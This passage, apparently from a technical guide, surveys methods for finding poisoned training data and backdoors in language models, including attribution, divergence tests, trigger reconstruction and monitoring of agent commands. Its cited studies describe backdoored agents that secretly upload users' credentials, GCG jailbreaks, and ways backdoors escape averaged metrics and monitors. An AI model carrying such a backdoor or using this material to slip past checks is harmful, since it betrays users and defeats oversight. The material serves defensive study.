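Computing gradients requires access to the model's weights. A developer that trains its own model has them, and so does anyone who fine-tunes an open one. A customer who uploads examples to a closed model's fine-tuning service would have to ask the provider to run either filter on that model. The customer might use a small open model instead, but would have to set a new threshold because the best thresholds differ so much between models. Neither team tested its filter on pre-training data.

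Scoring each source and type of task separately, and comparing examples only with others of similar length, removes the most obvious harmless explanations for a second peak. It also makes real differences easier to see, such as one contractor's short answers scoring consistently higher than everyone else's. Before relying on the automatic threshold, the company should run the filter on similar examples written by its own staff, since every flag there is a false alarm.

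The two gradient filters could also be used together. In the WebQA test with rare tokens as the trigger, GraCeFul flagged 301 examples, all of them poisoned, and GradSentry flagged about 611, including all 340 that were poisoned. A company could discard the examples GraCeFul flagged and have staff read the remaining 310 or so, which make up less than a tenth of the dataset and include 39 poisoned examples. This would save about 270 clean examples that GradSentry alone would have discarded. Nobody has tested this combination, and it relies on GraCeFul raising no false alarms, though it does raise them when the dataset contains no poison. The staff should therefore read a sample of GraCeFul's flagged examples first. If they find no poison there, the company should keep both groups until it has another reason to suspect them.

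## Tracing a bad behaviour back to the examples that caused it

A company may first learn about poisoned data from the behaviour of the finished model. Suppose a customer reports that the company's support chatbot told them to turn off their firewall. The company now has a sample of the bad behaviour, which the filters in the last section lacked, and can use it as the test item t in the one-step rule. Training data attribution then estimates how much each training example contributed to the chatbot's answer.

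### Influence functions

The surest test of an example is to remove it, retrain the model and see whether the answer changes. With 40,000 examples, that would take 40,000 training runs. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a tool from statistics that estimates the result without retraining. If there are n training examples, removing z changes the loss on t by about

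(1/n) g(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z)

A positive result means that the bad answer would be less likely without z.

Without H⁻¹, the formula would be the inner product from the one-step rule. H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average training loss curves in every direction. Multiplying by its inverse gives less weight to sharply curved directions, where the other training examples would pull the parameters back, and more weight to flat directions, where a change hardly affects the other examples.

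This weighting could matter for backdoors. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) argue that a well-hidden backdoor must lie mostly in flat directions, because a change in a steep one would disrupt the model's ordinary answers and reveal the backdoor.

The Hessian is hard to compute with because it has a row and a column for every parameter. For a model with 7 billion parameters, that is 49 billion billion entries. Building and inverting it takes on the order of np² + p³ operations, where n is the number of training examples and p is the number of parameters. Koh and Liang avoided this by approximating the product of H⁻¹ and g(t) directly and reusing it for every training example. On a small classifier of handwritten digits, their estimates for 500 training examples closely matched the results of removing each one and retraining.

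Even with shortcuts, the method is slow for language models. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) needed 20 hours to apply it to a 7-billion-parameter model and 5,000 examples, although they had trained only a small set of added weights. They ran out of memory with a 70-billion-parameter model. The formula also assumes that training has reached the bottom of a bowl-shaped loss, which seldom happens with large models.

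### TracIn

Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, dropped the Hessian. Their method, TracIn, applies the one-step rule to every training step that used z and adds up the estimated reductions in the loss on t. Doing this exactly would mean replaying the whole training run, so the practical version uses a few saved copies of the model, called checkpoints:

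TracIn(z, t) = η₁⟨g₁(z), g₁(t)⟩ + … + η_k⟨g_k(z), g_k(t)⟩

Here g₁ is the gradient at the first checkpoint, η₁ is the step size around that time, and k is the number of checkpoints. Examples with positive totals made the answer more likely, and those with negative totals made it less likely.

TracIn also handles copies better. If an attacker plants 250 nearly identical documents, removing any one of them changes almost nothing because 249 remain, so an accurate estimate of the effect of removing one would be close to zero for all 250. TracIn instead scores each copy based on the steps in which the model trained on it.

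The choice of checkpoints affects the result. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, warns that relying on a few checkpoints may make the estimates less accurate. In a test on a small digit classifier, Garima and colleagues found that a single checkpoint from the middle of training gave better estimates than the last one. By the end of training, the loss has flattened and the gradients are small. A company that may need to trace a behaviour later should therefore save checkpoints throughout training.

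### Ranking three examples

Suppose the support chatbot has only two parameters and one checkpoint, and the gradient for the firewall answer is (1, 2). The company scores three training examples:

| Training example | Gradient | Inner product | Cosine similarity | Product with inverse Hessian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-line reply about restarting a router | (8, 1) | 10 | 0.55 | 4 |
| Long guide to speeding up a computer by disabling its security software | (1, 3) | 7 | 0.99 | 6.25 |
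| Guide to setting up a firewall | (2, −2) | −2 | −0.32 | −3.5 |

The inner product ranks the harmless reply about the router as most suspicious because its gradient is very large, even though it points only loosely toward the firewall answer. This is a common problem with language models, because an example's gradient is usually an average over its tokens and tends to be larger for short answers. Cosine similarity ignores gradient size and ranks the bad guide first.

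The guide also ranks first when the inverse Hessian is included. The scores in the last column are calculated assuming that the loss curves four times as steeply along the first parameter as along the second, so the first entries count for only a quarter as much. Leaving out the Hessian can therefore change both the examples' scores and their order.

### Harmful effects from harmless-looking data

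He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, used gradients to study why fine-tuning on ordinary instructions can weaken a model's refusals. They took two public sets of instructions and answers, Alpaca and Dolly, and removed anything openly harmful. They then scored each remaining example by

⟨g(z), g_harm⟩ − ⟨g(z), g_safe⟩

where g_harm is the average gradient of ten harmful answers and g_safe is the average gradient of safe replies to the same requests.

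Llama-2-7B-Chat, a 2023 model, gave harmful answers to 66.5 percent of harmful requests after fine-tuning on the 100 highest-scoring examples from Alpaca, compared with 13.0 percent after fine-tuning on 100 random examples. With examples from Dolly, the figures were 53.3 and 8.2 percent. The chosen Alpaca examples were mostly lists, bullet points and maths questions, yet they led to about as many harmful answers as 100 openly harmful examples did (65.8 percent).

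Subtracting the similarity to safe replies was essential. When He and colleagues ranked the Dolly examples only by their similarity to harmful answers, training on the top 100 produced harmful answers 4.9 percent of the time and training on the bottom 100 did so 47.9 percent of the time, so the ranking was nearly backwards. They suspect that something else about the examples affected the scores. A company tracing the firewall answer could likewise subtract each example's similarity to a good answer to the same question.

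### Scoring a million examples

Storing a full gradient for every example in a large dataset is impractical. In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) compressed gradients enough to trace behaviour in models with up to 70 billion parameters and datasets with up to 3.8 million training examples. In *Follow the Gradient* (October 2026), Saket Reddy and colleagues, most of them at DatologyAI, simplified this method and named the result SimpleLoRIF.

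In each layer of the model, an example's gradient is a large table of numbers. SimpleLoRIF uses fixed random numbers to shrink it to 32 rows and 32 columns, which roughly preserves inner products. It then keeps only the strongest pattern in the small table, a column u multiplied by a row v, so that 64 numbers replace 1,024. The similarity of two examples is

s(z, t) = Σ ⟨u(z), u(t)⟩ ⟨v(z), v(t)⟩

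added up over the layers.

SimpleLoRIF also uses gradients from only the last four transformer blocks, the repeated groups of layers that make up a language model. Software computes gradients from the output backward, so it can stop after four blocks and skip most of the work. The researchers chose four by testing how well the compressed gradients predicted which maths problems a model would newly learn to solve. Four blocks gave an AUC of 0.684, two gave 0.65, and six or eight added little. These savings let them process all 939,343 examples of Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning dataset, in about an hour on eight H100 chips.

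They left out LoRIF's curvature correction, which takes the place of the inverse Hessian, because they needed only a ranking and not exact estimates of influence. That reason isn't convincing, since the correction can change the ranking. They also didn't include it among the four settings they varied to balance speed and accuracy.

### Tracing emergent misalignment

The researchers first tried SimpleLoRIF on emergent misalignment. They used the insecure code and the matching secure code from Betley's study, and a Qwen model and a Mistral model that others had fine-tuned on the insecure code. They asked both models questions unrelated to programming and kept the clearly misaligned answers as targets. They then scored each coding example by its average similarity to these targets.

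The table below gives the AUC for ranking insecure examples above secure ones. The last column shows the result when the gradients came from the same model before it had trained on insecure code.

| Model used for gradients | Source of the misaligned answers | AUC after insecure-code training | AUC before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Mistral | 0.865 | 0.431 |
| Mistral | Qwen | 0.832 | 0.502 |
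| Qwen | Qwen | 0.604 | 0.552 |
| Qwen | Mistral | 0.247 | 0.535 |

The Mistral result is impressive because the insecure code has nothing obvious in common with the misaligned answers. The Qwen result is only a little better than guessing, and a smaller Qwen model that had never trained on the insecure code did almost as well, with an AUC of 0.590.

Borrowing bad answers from another model can reverse the ranking. The 0.247 means that secure code got the higher score in about three-quarters of comparisons, so a company that deleted the highest-scoring examples would have thrown away mostly good code. The last column shows that the signal was weak or absent until the model had trained on the bad data, so here the method could help with an investigation but not with screening the dataset beforehand.

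### SafeTulu

Reddy and colleagues had more success with ordinary fine-tuning data. They used gradients from a Qwen model with only 0.6 billion parameters to compare every example in Tulu 3 with 43,469 unsafe answers from a public safety dataset. They then removed the 20 percent of Tulu 3 examples most similar to the unsafe answers, called the remaining data SafeTulu, and trained larger models from three families on it.

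To test the models, they used GCG, an automated jailbreak that searches for a string of characters to add to a harmful request so that the model complies. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded, averaged over three training runs. The judge was a language model that rated each example's safety, and the "He" column uses He and colleagues' scoring method. Each filter removed 20 percent of the data.

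| Model | All data | Random removal | Judge | He | SafeTulu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7 | 52.0 | 47.3 | 46.3 | 37.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0 | 40.0 | 39.0 | 35.3 | 30.3 |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48.3 | 48.0 | 46.3 | 49.0 | 41.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7 | 9.7 | 8.7 | 9.3 | 7.0 |

The paper's headline cut of "up to 22%" is the relative drop for the Qwen model, from 47.7 to 37.0 percent. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model had a larger relative drop of about 40 percent, but random removal accounts for nearly half of it. SafeTulu also did best against a second jailbreak that works through a conversation, though the gains were smaller, at 3 to 7 percentage points. Scores on tests of general ability mostly stayed close to those of models trained on all the data.

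Removing more data didn't always help. For the smaller Llama model, the attack's success rate fell steadily until the filter had removed 20 percent of the examples, but the rate was back up to 39.0 percent when the filter removed 40 percent. The filter may have been discarding useful safety examples by then. Even at 20 percent, it removed about 40 percent of two subsets of safety training data, including a refusal to help with trading illegal pornography. Such an example may score high because it covers a similar subject to the unsafe answers, even though it teaches the opposite behaviour.

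Tulu 3 is not known to contain deliberately poisoned data. The experiment shows that gradients can find data that weakens safety by accident, but not that they can find data an attacker has tried to hide.

### Tracing planted backdoors

Two recent studies tested attribution on backdoors the researchers had planted. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* fine-tuned three models on 5,000 examples, 250 of which contained a short trigger and an answer with altered sentiment, then scored the training examples against prompts that set off the backdoor. Influence functions, TracIn and five related methods each had between about 3 and 10 poisoned examples in their top 100, little better than the roughly 5 expected from picking 100 at random.

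Almost all of the 100 examples ranked highest by RepT, the team's own method, were poisoned. RepT compares the model's internal state at the end of each prompt, along with the change in that state that would make the first word of the answer more likely, rather than comparing how the model's weights should change. The poisoned prompts and the test prompts all began with the same trigger, so much of RepT's success may have come from recognising it. That would still help a company that knows which prompt caused the problem, though less so if many innocent examples also contained the trigger.

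Most of the same team addressed that case a year later in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on science questions containing a trigger, which was paired with wrong answers in certain contexts and correct answers in others. The fine-tuned model gave the attacker's answer 80.9 percent of the time when the trigger appeared in the right context.

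TracIn's success depended on which part of the bad answer the researchers used as the target. When they used the model's raw score for the wrong answer choice, 84 percent of the examples in the top tenth of the ranking were poisoned. When they used the loss averaged over the whole response, including the explanation, the share fell to 50 percent. The loss on the explanation alone gave 11 percent, about the same as random selection. A company should therefore target the few words that make the answer wrong, such as the instruction to turn off the firewall, and leave out the polite sentences around them.

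Adding up scores over training also helped. With the same target, gradient similarity from a single step produced a top tenth that was only 22 percent poison. Comparing internal states alone raised this to 49 percent, but flagged harmless examples containing the trigger twice as often as random selection did.

The researchers then removed the examples in the top tenth of TracIn's best ranking and retrained the model. The attack success rate fell to about 5 percent, and accuracy on clean questions barely changed. The results of random selection suggest that about a tenth of the data was poisoned, so roughly one in six poisoned examples probably remained, which was too few to keep this backdoor working well.

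In both studies the researchers knew exactly what the backdoor did and could set it off at will. A company with one customer complaint may not know whether the cause was a trigger, the topic or chance. Neither study shows how well attribution would work against poison designed to evade it. Clarke and colleagues also warn that scoring examples individually can miss their combined effect.

### When the training data is missing

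Attribution can rank only data that the investigator has. Vetter and colleagues tried to trace emergent misalignment in four models back to pre-training documents, but the developers had not released the pre-training data, so the researchers searched a public web corpus instead. They could find documents of the relevant kind but could not tell whether any of the models had trained on them.

Keenan and colleagues offer a partial substitute for tracing when someone has downloaded a model without its training data. Their method needs a small set of trusted examples on which the model behaves normally. It makes many small random changes to the weights and checks whether the loss on a new answer rises and falls with the losses on the trusted examples. If it doesn't, the answer probably comes from some unusual process inside the model. The method separated backdoored answers from normal ones with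 an AUC of at least 0.98 for several types of language-model backdoor. It can't identify the training example responsible, but it can flag the answer for the developer to trace.

### What to do after a hit

The company should first stop the harm by taking the chatbot offline or going back to an earlier version that doesn't give the bad answer.

The company should then quarantine the highest-scoring examples, keeping them out of training but not deleting them, because they are evidence. It can use its inventory of sources to check whether many of them came from the same place. Suppose the company has 40,000 fine-tuning examples and one contractor wrote 500 of them. By chance, about 5 of the top 400 would be that contractor's work. If 180 of the 400 are, the company should quarantine all 500, including those with low scores. The contractor may be innocent, since an assignment to write about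 firewalls could produce the same pattern. Someone has to read the examples before accusing anyone.

The company then retrains the model without the quarantined data, starting from a checkpoint saved before the model first trained on any of it. As a control, it trains a second model with the same number of examples removed at random. If both models stop giving the bad answer, the company hasn't shown that it found the cause. *TraceGuard* (2026) describes this control for another filter, and random removal did not suppress the attacks to a comparable degree.

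To confirm that the behaviour is gone, the company should try many versions of the original prompt, with and without the suspected trigger, because a handful of good answers proves little. If 300 independent attempts produce no bad answer, the true rate on prompts of that kind is probably below 1 percent (the upper limit, at 95 percent confidence, is about 3 divided by the number of attempts). If the behaviour persists, the new model has probably learned it again from undetected poison, a problem that Schoepf and Foster describe in *Potion* (2024). The company then has to trace the behaviour again in the retrained model and remove more of the poisoned examples.

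Adding corrective examples can sometimes replace removing the bad ones. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) describes models that had learned from unbalanced data to reject true statements. Removing the examples responsible reduced the problem, and so did adding examples of accepting true statements. For a backdoor, the corrective examples should pair the trigger with good answers, since similar data without the trigger strengthened the backdoor in Clarke's experiments.

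Retraining is affordable if the poison entered during fine-tuning but may cost too much if it entered during pre-training. Unlearning methods, which try to remove the effect of chosen examples from a finished model, are a weak substitute. According to *Position* (2026), a paper on how researchers use the term "unlearning", these methods often fail to remove poisoned behaviour even when given exactly the poisoned examples.

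*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) tests a method for removing a backdoor when the defender doesn't know its trigger. The researchers installed a second backdoor in an already backdoored Qwen3-8B agent, then trained the agent to ignore it, hoping this would also remove the original. Installing the second backdoor erased the original in about 56 percent of 115 experiments. In 19 others, the original trigger survived but set off the new behaviour. Training the second backdoor away then removed almost all the original backdoors that had survived, though traces of the original trigger remained in the agent whose internal activity the researchers examined.

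They also tested agents with two to four backdoors each. When they trained away a known one, 52 of the 60 others they checked also stopped working, but 8 did not. A company that removes one backdoor this way may still have another, and it has no sample of that behaviour to trace. If it can't afford to retrain, it is safer to keep using a version built before the suspect data arrived.

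## Comparing a suspect model's behaviour with a reference

A company often has to check a finished model for poisoning without a known bad answer to trace. It may have downloaded the model, or trained it on data it can no longer inspect. It can still give the model ordinary prompts and compare the outputs with those of a model it trusts more. The measured difference between the two sets of outputs is called behavioural divergence. This comparison catches some poisoning easily, but a backdoor changes almost nothing on ordinary prompts. To find one, the company has to provoke the hidden behaviour or look inside the model.

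### Choosing the reference

The obvious reference for a suspect model is the base model it was fine-tuned from, but most differences between the two will be harmless, because fine-tuning is supposed to change a model. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters. The base model scored 67.0 percent on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, and the backdoored version scored 55.6 percent. A third model, fine-tuned in the same way but without the poisoned examples, scored 55.3 percent. Ordinary fine-tuning therefore explains the drop, which someone comparing only the first two models might have blamed on the poison.

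A clean fine-tune like that third model is the best reference, because it differs from the suspect only in lacking the poison. It is also the hardest to get, because the company needs the base model, the training recipe and data it knows to be clean. A company with all three could use the clean model instead of the suspect, so clean fine-tunes are most useful to researchers and to sites that host other people's models.

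A company that updates its own model can compare each version with the previous one to see what the latest update changed. This comparison misses poison from earlier updates because both versions contain it. Comparing with the base model likewise misses any poison in the pre-training data. Without a usable reference, the company can only look for behaviour that would be alarming in any model, such as an agent uploading passwords.

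### Measuring the difference

Reading answers side by side misses small shifts, and a model may word the same answer differently each time. If the company can see each model's probabilities for the next token, it can calculate the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence between them. Write P(x) for the probability that the suspect model gives to token x, and Q(x) for the reference model's. Then

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) ln(P(x) / Q(x))

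added up over all possible tokens. Suppose there are only three, with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 in the suspect model and 0.6, 0.25 and 0.15 in the reference. The divergence is

0.7 ln(0.7/0.6) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.25) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.15) ≈ 0.023

The divergence is measured in nats because the formula uses natural logarithms. It is zero when the distributions are the same and positive otherwise. It reaches about 5 nats if the suspect model gives a probability of 100 percent to a token that the reference gives 0.7 percent. Swapping the two models in the example changes the result from 0.023 to 0.024, so the company should always put them in the same order.

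To compare two models on a set of prompts, the company runs both on the same text, calculates the divergence at each token and takes the average. Both models have to split text into the same tokens, as a base model and its fine-tunes normally do.

### Why an average can hide a backdoor

Suppose the trigger appears in one of 10,000 test prompts, where it shifts the output by 5 nats, and the backdoor has no effect on the others. The average divergence rises by

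5 / 10,000 = 0.0005

Clean models also differ from one another. Suppose that two clean models fine-tuned with different random seeds (the numbers that fix the random choices made during training) diverge by 0.05 on average. That would be 100 times the backdoor's effect on the average, and the trigger would have to appear in 1 percent of the prompts for the backdoor to add as much.

Ranking the prompts by divergence works better than averaging, because a prompt with a 5-nat shift would be near the top of the list. But the test set has to contain the trigger. If one ordinary prompt in 10,000 contains the trigger, a random sample of 1,000 has less than a 10 percent chance of including one, and if the trigger is a made-up phrase, the chance is practically zero.

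### Do benchmark scores give poisoning away?

Two studies, published in July and September 2026, reached opposite conclusions about whether standard tests can reveal a backdoor.

For *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) made about 800 backdoored models from six original models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The triggers included the word "pls", a phrase about the year, names for Joe Biden, Gen-Z slang and any discussion of Elon Musk. Depending on the model, the backdoor made it comply with harmful requests, classify them as safe, write very gloomy answers or disparage Musk. For most of the models, they poisoned 10 percent of the fine-tuning examples.

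Hughes and colleagues also trained a matching clean model for each configuration and compared scores on four standard tests. The backdoored models' average scores stayed within about 2.5 percent of the clean models', but their TruthfulQA scores differed by up to 10 percent. TruthfulQA scores fell in models with a backdoor that suppressed refusals and rose in models with a backdoor that changed the tone of answers. A company that watched only for falling scores would therefore miss the second group. The researchers conclude that routinely monitoring these scores can serve as a defence.

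Pallakonda's team studied agents that carry out tasks by typing commands. When the date in its instructions falls in 2026, a backdoored agent does what the user asked but also uploads the user's credentials to the attacker without mentioning it. This is model poisoning, because the attacker trains and publishes the model, though the backdoor comes from added training examples. The six backdoored models uploaded credentials for at least 99.6 percent of requests with the trigger and at most 0.6 percent without it. The table shows scores on four safety and factuality tests, in percent, for the clean fine-tunes and the simplest backdoored version of each size.

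| Test | 4B, clean | 4B, backdoored | 8B, clean | 8B, backdoored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common falsehoods) | 52.0 | 48.5 | 55.3 | 55.6 |
| BBQ (social bias) | 76.6 | 75.0 | 92.3 | 84.6 |
| XSTest (needless refusals) | 79.7 | 82.7 | 84.0 | 86.4 |
| CrowS-Pairs (stereotypes) | 28.7 | 25.5 | 35.4 | 33.0 |

Pallakonda and colleagues conclude that these tests do not separate backdoored models from clean ones. The only large gap, 7.7 points on BBQ, appears at just one model size. They had only one clean model per size, so they can't rule out chance.

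A gap of 7.7 points is not much smaller than the largest shifts in ToxScreen, but one team treats such a gap as a warning sign and the other as possible noise. The ToxScreen shifts are harder to put down to chance because their average direction depended on the type of backdoor. The difference between the backdoors may also matter, since training a model to be gloomy or to stop refusing could easily affect how it answers quiz questions, while training it to add a command to its work has little to do with such questions.

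Hughes and colleagues intended the ToxScreen signal for defenders who have no clean reference model, but they measured the shifts against clean fine-tunes. In the SilentCall study, ordinary fine-tuning alone lowered the 8B model's TruthfulQA score by 11.7 points, so a defender without a clean fine-tune for comparison can infer very little from a 10-point change.

### Why untriggered changes are easier to catch

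A tester can detect poison that changes answers to ordinary prompts without designing special prompts to expose it. If the poison raises the divergence by 0.5 nats on a fifth of prompts, the average rises by 0.1 nats, which is 200 times the effect of the backdoor in the earlier example. Even a few dozen prompts will almost certainly include some that the poison affects.

A backdoor also becomes easy to see when the attacker uses too much poison. Pallakonda and colleagues trained 161 versions of the 4B model with different numbers of clean and poisoned examples. Of the 27 backdoored models trained on more poisoned than clean examples, 20 also made the upload on over 2 percent of ordinary prompts, compared with 5 of the other 36 backdoored models. The last column of the table is calculated from the median rate.

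| Clean training examples | Models with a working backdoor | Median upload rate without the trigger | Prompts needed for a 95% chance of seeing an upload |
|---|---|---|---|
| 795 | 11 | 94% | 2 |
| 1,193 | 10 | 86% | 2 |
| 1,591 | 7 | 13% | 22 |
| 1,988 | 7 | 0.5% | about 600 |
| 2,386 | 5 | 0.5% | about 600 |
| 3,181 | 23 | 0.3% | about 1,000 |

An outsider who slips examples into someone else's dataset is unlikely to make this mistake, because the victim supplies plenty of clean data. As in Clarke's experiments, this data helps keep the backdoor from activating without its trigger.

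### Drift between versions

A company that compares each model update only with the previous one can miss a large cumulative change. Suppose a model chooses between two answers about a product, and users' votes raise the probability of the glowing one from 50 percent by two percentage points a month. The KL divergence from the previous month's model is only about 0.001 nats each time. After a year the probability is 74 percent, and the divergence from the original model is 0.12 nats, about 150 times the first month's figure. For small changes, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the change, so twelve equal steps in one direction produce about 144 times the divergence of one step, while random changes that partly cancel out produce much less.

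Comparing the model with its original release, as recommended earlier for chatbots that learn from their users, would detect this change. The company can set the alarm threshold by training the same version several times with different random seeds and measuring how much the results differ.

The comparison should measure divergence for each topic separately as well as overall. If a topic makes up 2 percent of the prompts and its divergence rises by 0.3 nats, the overall average rises by only 0.006 nats, but the topic's own average rises by the full 0.3. Legitimate updates change answers too, so someone has to read the answers that changed most.

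### Provoking the hidden behaviour

The remaining methods try to reach a backdoor whose trigger the company doesn't know. They need different kinds of access:

| What the company can see | What it can do |
|---|---|
| The model's text output | Feed each output back in as the next prompt |
| An agent's commands | Check each command before it runs |
| The weights | Sample at high temperature, or try to reconstruct the trigger |
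| The weights and the base model | Monitor the model's activity along the main directions of change |
| The weights, the base model and the training recipe | Train a clean fine-tune and compare how far the weights moved |
| Every training step | Repeat the steps and compare the results |

Temperature is a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses each token. At temperature T, the software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. If the only two possible tokens have probabilities of 99.99 and 0.01 percent, a temperature of 2 increases the unlikely token's probability to about 1 percent.

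Pallakonda and colleagues ran their models at temperature 2 on 1,000 ordinary prompts, ten times each. The backdoored models tried to upload the credentials for 2.1 to 4.1 percent of the prompts, even without the trigger. The clean fine-tunes never did so in 12,000 attempts at high temperatures. But the researchers knew the upload address and searched for it. A company would need a general way to recognise dangerous commands, and nobody has tested the method with one.

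Hasan and Hossain (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, use a method that needs only text. They give the model an ordinary prompt, send its answer back as the next prompt, and repeat up to ten times. The text tends to drift toward the model's fine-tuning data. One backdoored model, given the prompt "Can you help me?", first produced a question about what the user needed. By the third round its questions were about data, and in the sixth it produced one of its planted outputs.

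The test used 20 opening prompts on each of six backdoored models with 3 to 15 billion parameters. The loop produced a planted output in 23 of the 120 chains and in five of the six models. Sending the same prompt ten times worked for only one of the 120 combinations of prompt and model.

This was an easy test, because 80 percent of the fine-tuning examples were poisoned and the planted outputs were names of attacks, such as "data breach", which a word search can find. Even so, the result for one of the five models is doubtful. The clean version of Llama-3.2 set off two false alarms by mentioning surveillance, one of them in a list of uses for AI. The backdoored version set off only one alarm, also for surveillance, in a chain that began with "What is AI?", so it may also have been false. A company that rejected any model that set off an alarm would have rejected both versions. Stopping after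 four rounds removed the false alarms and kept all five detections, but Hasan and Hossain tested this limit on the same results that suggested it.

### Reconstructing the trigger

A more direct approach is to recover the trigger from the model itself. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner developed at Microsoft that needs only the model's files. It relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise poisoned examples.

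The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and the model generates both a message and an answer. A backdoored model often reproduces poisoned examples, including the trigger. The scanner repeats this with 510 different sampling settings and collects the strings that recur.

The scanner then places pieces of these strings before ordinary questions and checks each candidate for three signs that it is a trigger: the model's attention heads carry little information from the candidate to the question, the model becomes unusually sure of its next tokens, and its output moves far from its normal answer. The scanner measures the third sign with a form of KL divergence, using the same model without the candidate as the reference. Finally, it tests the ten best candidates on more questions to see whether any substantially changes the model's behaviour.

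The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that made a model repeat a fixed hateful sentence, and five of six that made it write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models, the actual rate of false alarms could still be as high as about 20 percent. The scanner doesn't have to recover the whole trigger, because part of one is often enough to set off the backdoor. In one very small model, a single token from the trigger did so about half the time.

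The search requires no knowledge of what the backdoor does, although Bullwinkel and colleagues write this of the whole method. The final test uses a different score for each type of backdoor. The score for insecure code relies on a program that finds security flaws, and a backdoor that slants opinions would need its own score. The scanner doesn't look for ordinary malware in the model's files, which Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) leaves to conventional scanning tools.

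The bigger limit is that the scanner works mainly on triggers with fixed wording. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor that responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts sampled from that model was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have triggered it. The experiment used short texts and a single sampling setting, so it wasn't a full trial of Microsoft's scanner. Still, when the trigger is a topic, there is no fixed string that could recur in the samples.

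Hughes and colleagues tested a brute-force search for triggers, assuming the defender knows which behaviour to look for. They took about 24,000 random tokens, added the planted trigger, and inserted each candidate into about 150 prompts. The trigger produced the behaviour more often than any other candidate in 14 of 28 tests and was among the top three in 17. But the researchers had added the trigger to the pool themselves, so the test shows only that a defender can often recognise a trigger after trying it. Searching a model's whole vocabulary could find a single-token trigger such as "pls", but would require millions of answers from the model. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about a billion two-token phrases, far too many to try.

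Strings unrelated to the backdoor also scored highly. In one model, 97 percent of the random candidates made harmful prompts count as safe. Gradient-based searches for the trigger found only general jailbreaks of this kind, never the planted phrase. Hughes and colleagues argue that a model so easy to jailbreak is suspicious in itself. This weakness is a reason not to deploy the model, but clumsy fine-tuning could also cause it.

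A measurement inside the model separated planted triggers from jailbreaks more successfully. It tracks how strongly the internal signal for refusing depends on the input and the later layers' weights together. Planted triggers usually reduced this dependence sharply, but most jailbreaks did not. The cut-off is uncertain because the paper gives 0.70 in its methods and applies 0.80 in its results.

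Triggers based on meaning were easier to find by chance than their design suggests. A backdoor trained to activate on names for Joe Biden also activated on "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" in up to 97 percent of tests. A tester who tries a few examples from many categories may therefore activate such a backdoor without guessing the exact trigger.

### Comparing weights before and after fine-tuning

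Pallakonda and colleagues also tested whether a backdoor can be detected from how much fine-tuning changes the weights. For each table of weights, they compared the distribution of values before and after fine-tuning using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, which runs from 0 to 1. For the 4B models, the largest value was 0.0030 after clean fine-tuning and 0.0067 after backdoored fine-tuning. For the 8B models, it was 0.0280 after clean fine-tuning and 0.0410 after backdoored fine-tuning.

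The clean 8B model moved about four times as far as the backdoored 4B model, so no single threshold suits every model. The company has to train a clean fine-tune with the same recipe for comparison. The backdoored models had also trained for twice as many steps as the clean ones. After the same number of steps, they had moved 1.95 times as far as the clean model at 4B but only 1.25 times as far at 8B, below the researchers' suggested alarm level of 1.3. The researchers didn't train a model on a harmless second behaviour, such as adding a log entry in certain years, so the audit may detect any additional skill, not only a malicious one.

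*Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) describes a method that doesn't need a clean fine-tune. It subtracts the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's and applies a singular value decomposition to the difference, as GradSentry does to gradients. This gives the main directions in which fine-tuning changed the model, and the method keeps 20 of them from each of two weight matrices per layer.

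While the model handles ordinary prompts, software measures how closely its internal activity lines up with each direction and records the highest and lowest values. It flags any later prompt that produces a value outside this range. In nine tests with different backdoors, the method flagged 93 to 100 percent of the outputs produced with a trigger and less than 1 percent of harmless ones. It was less reliable on broader changes. For three models trained to forget certain subjects, it detected 36 to 95 percent of prompts about those subjects.

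False alarms become rarer as the software processes more ordinary prompts. After n − 1 of them, the chance that the next one sets a new high or low in a given direction is at most about 2/n, so for t directions the false positive rate is at most about 2t/n. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions and would need about 256,000 prompts to guarantee a rate of at most 1 percent. The real rate should be lower, because one unusual prompt often falls outside several ranges at once.

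The method catches a trigger only when somebody uses it. The software can respond by removing the model's activity along the suspicious direction before the model finishes its answer. After each alarm, the software widens its normal range to include the new value, so the same trigger may pass unnoticed next time unless staff undo the change. Poison in the base model is harder to catch because it is in both sets of weights and cancels out when one is subtracted from the other.

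### Checking an agent's commands

If the suspect model is an agent, the company can check each command before it runs, without a reference model or access to the weights. In the SilentCall study, a small classifier labelled each command safe, doubtful or critical. A larger language model then read the conversation and judged whether each critical command served the user's request.

The researchers tested this on 10,007 commands, 3,181 of which were the planted upload. The two stages together caught every upload and wrongly flagged 1.73 percent of the legitimate commands, compared with 16.35 percent for the classifier alone. Every malicious command was the same upload in a different conversation, which makes the perfect detection rate less impressive. Checking commands also does nothing against a backdoor that harms people through text, such as bad medical advice.

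### Checking each training step

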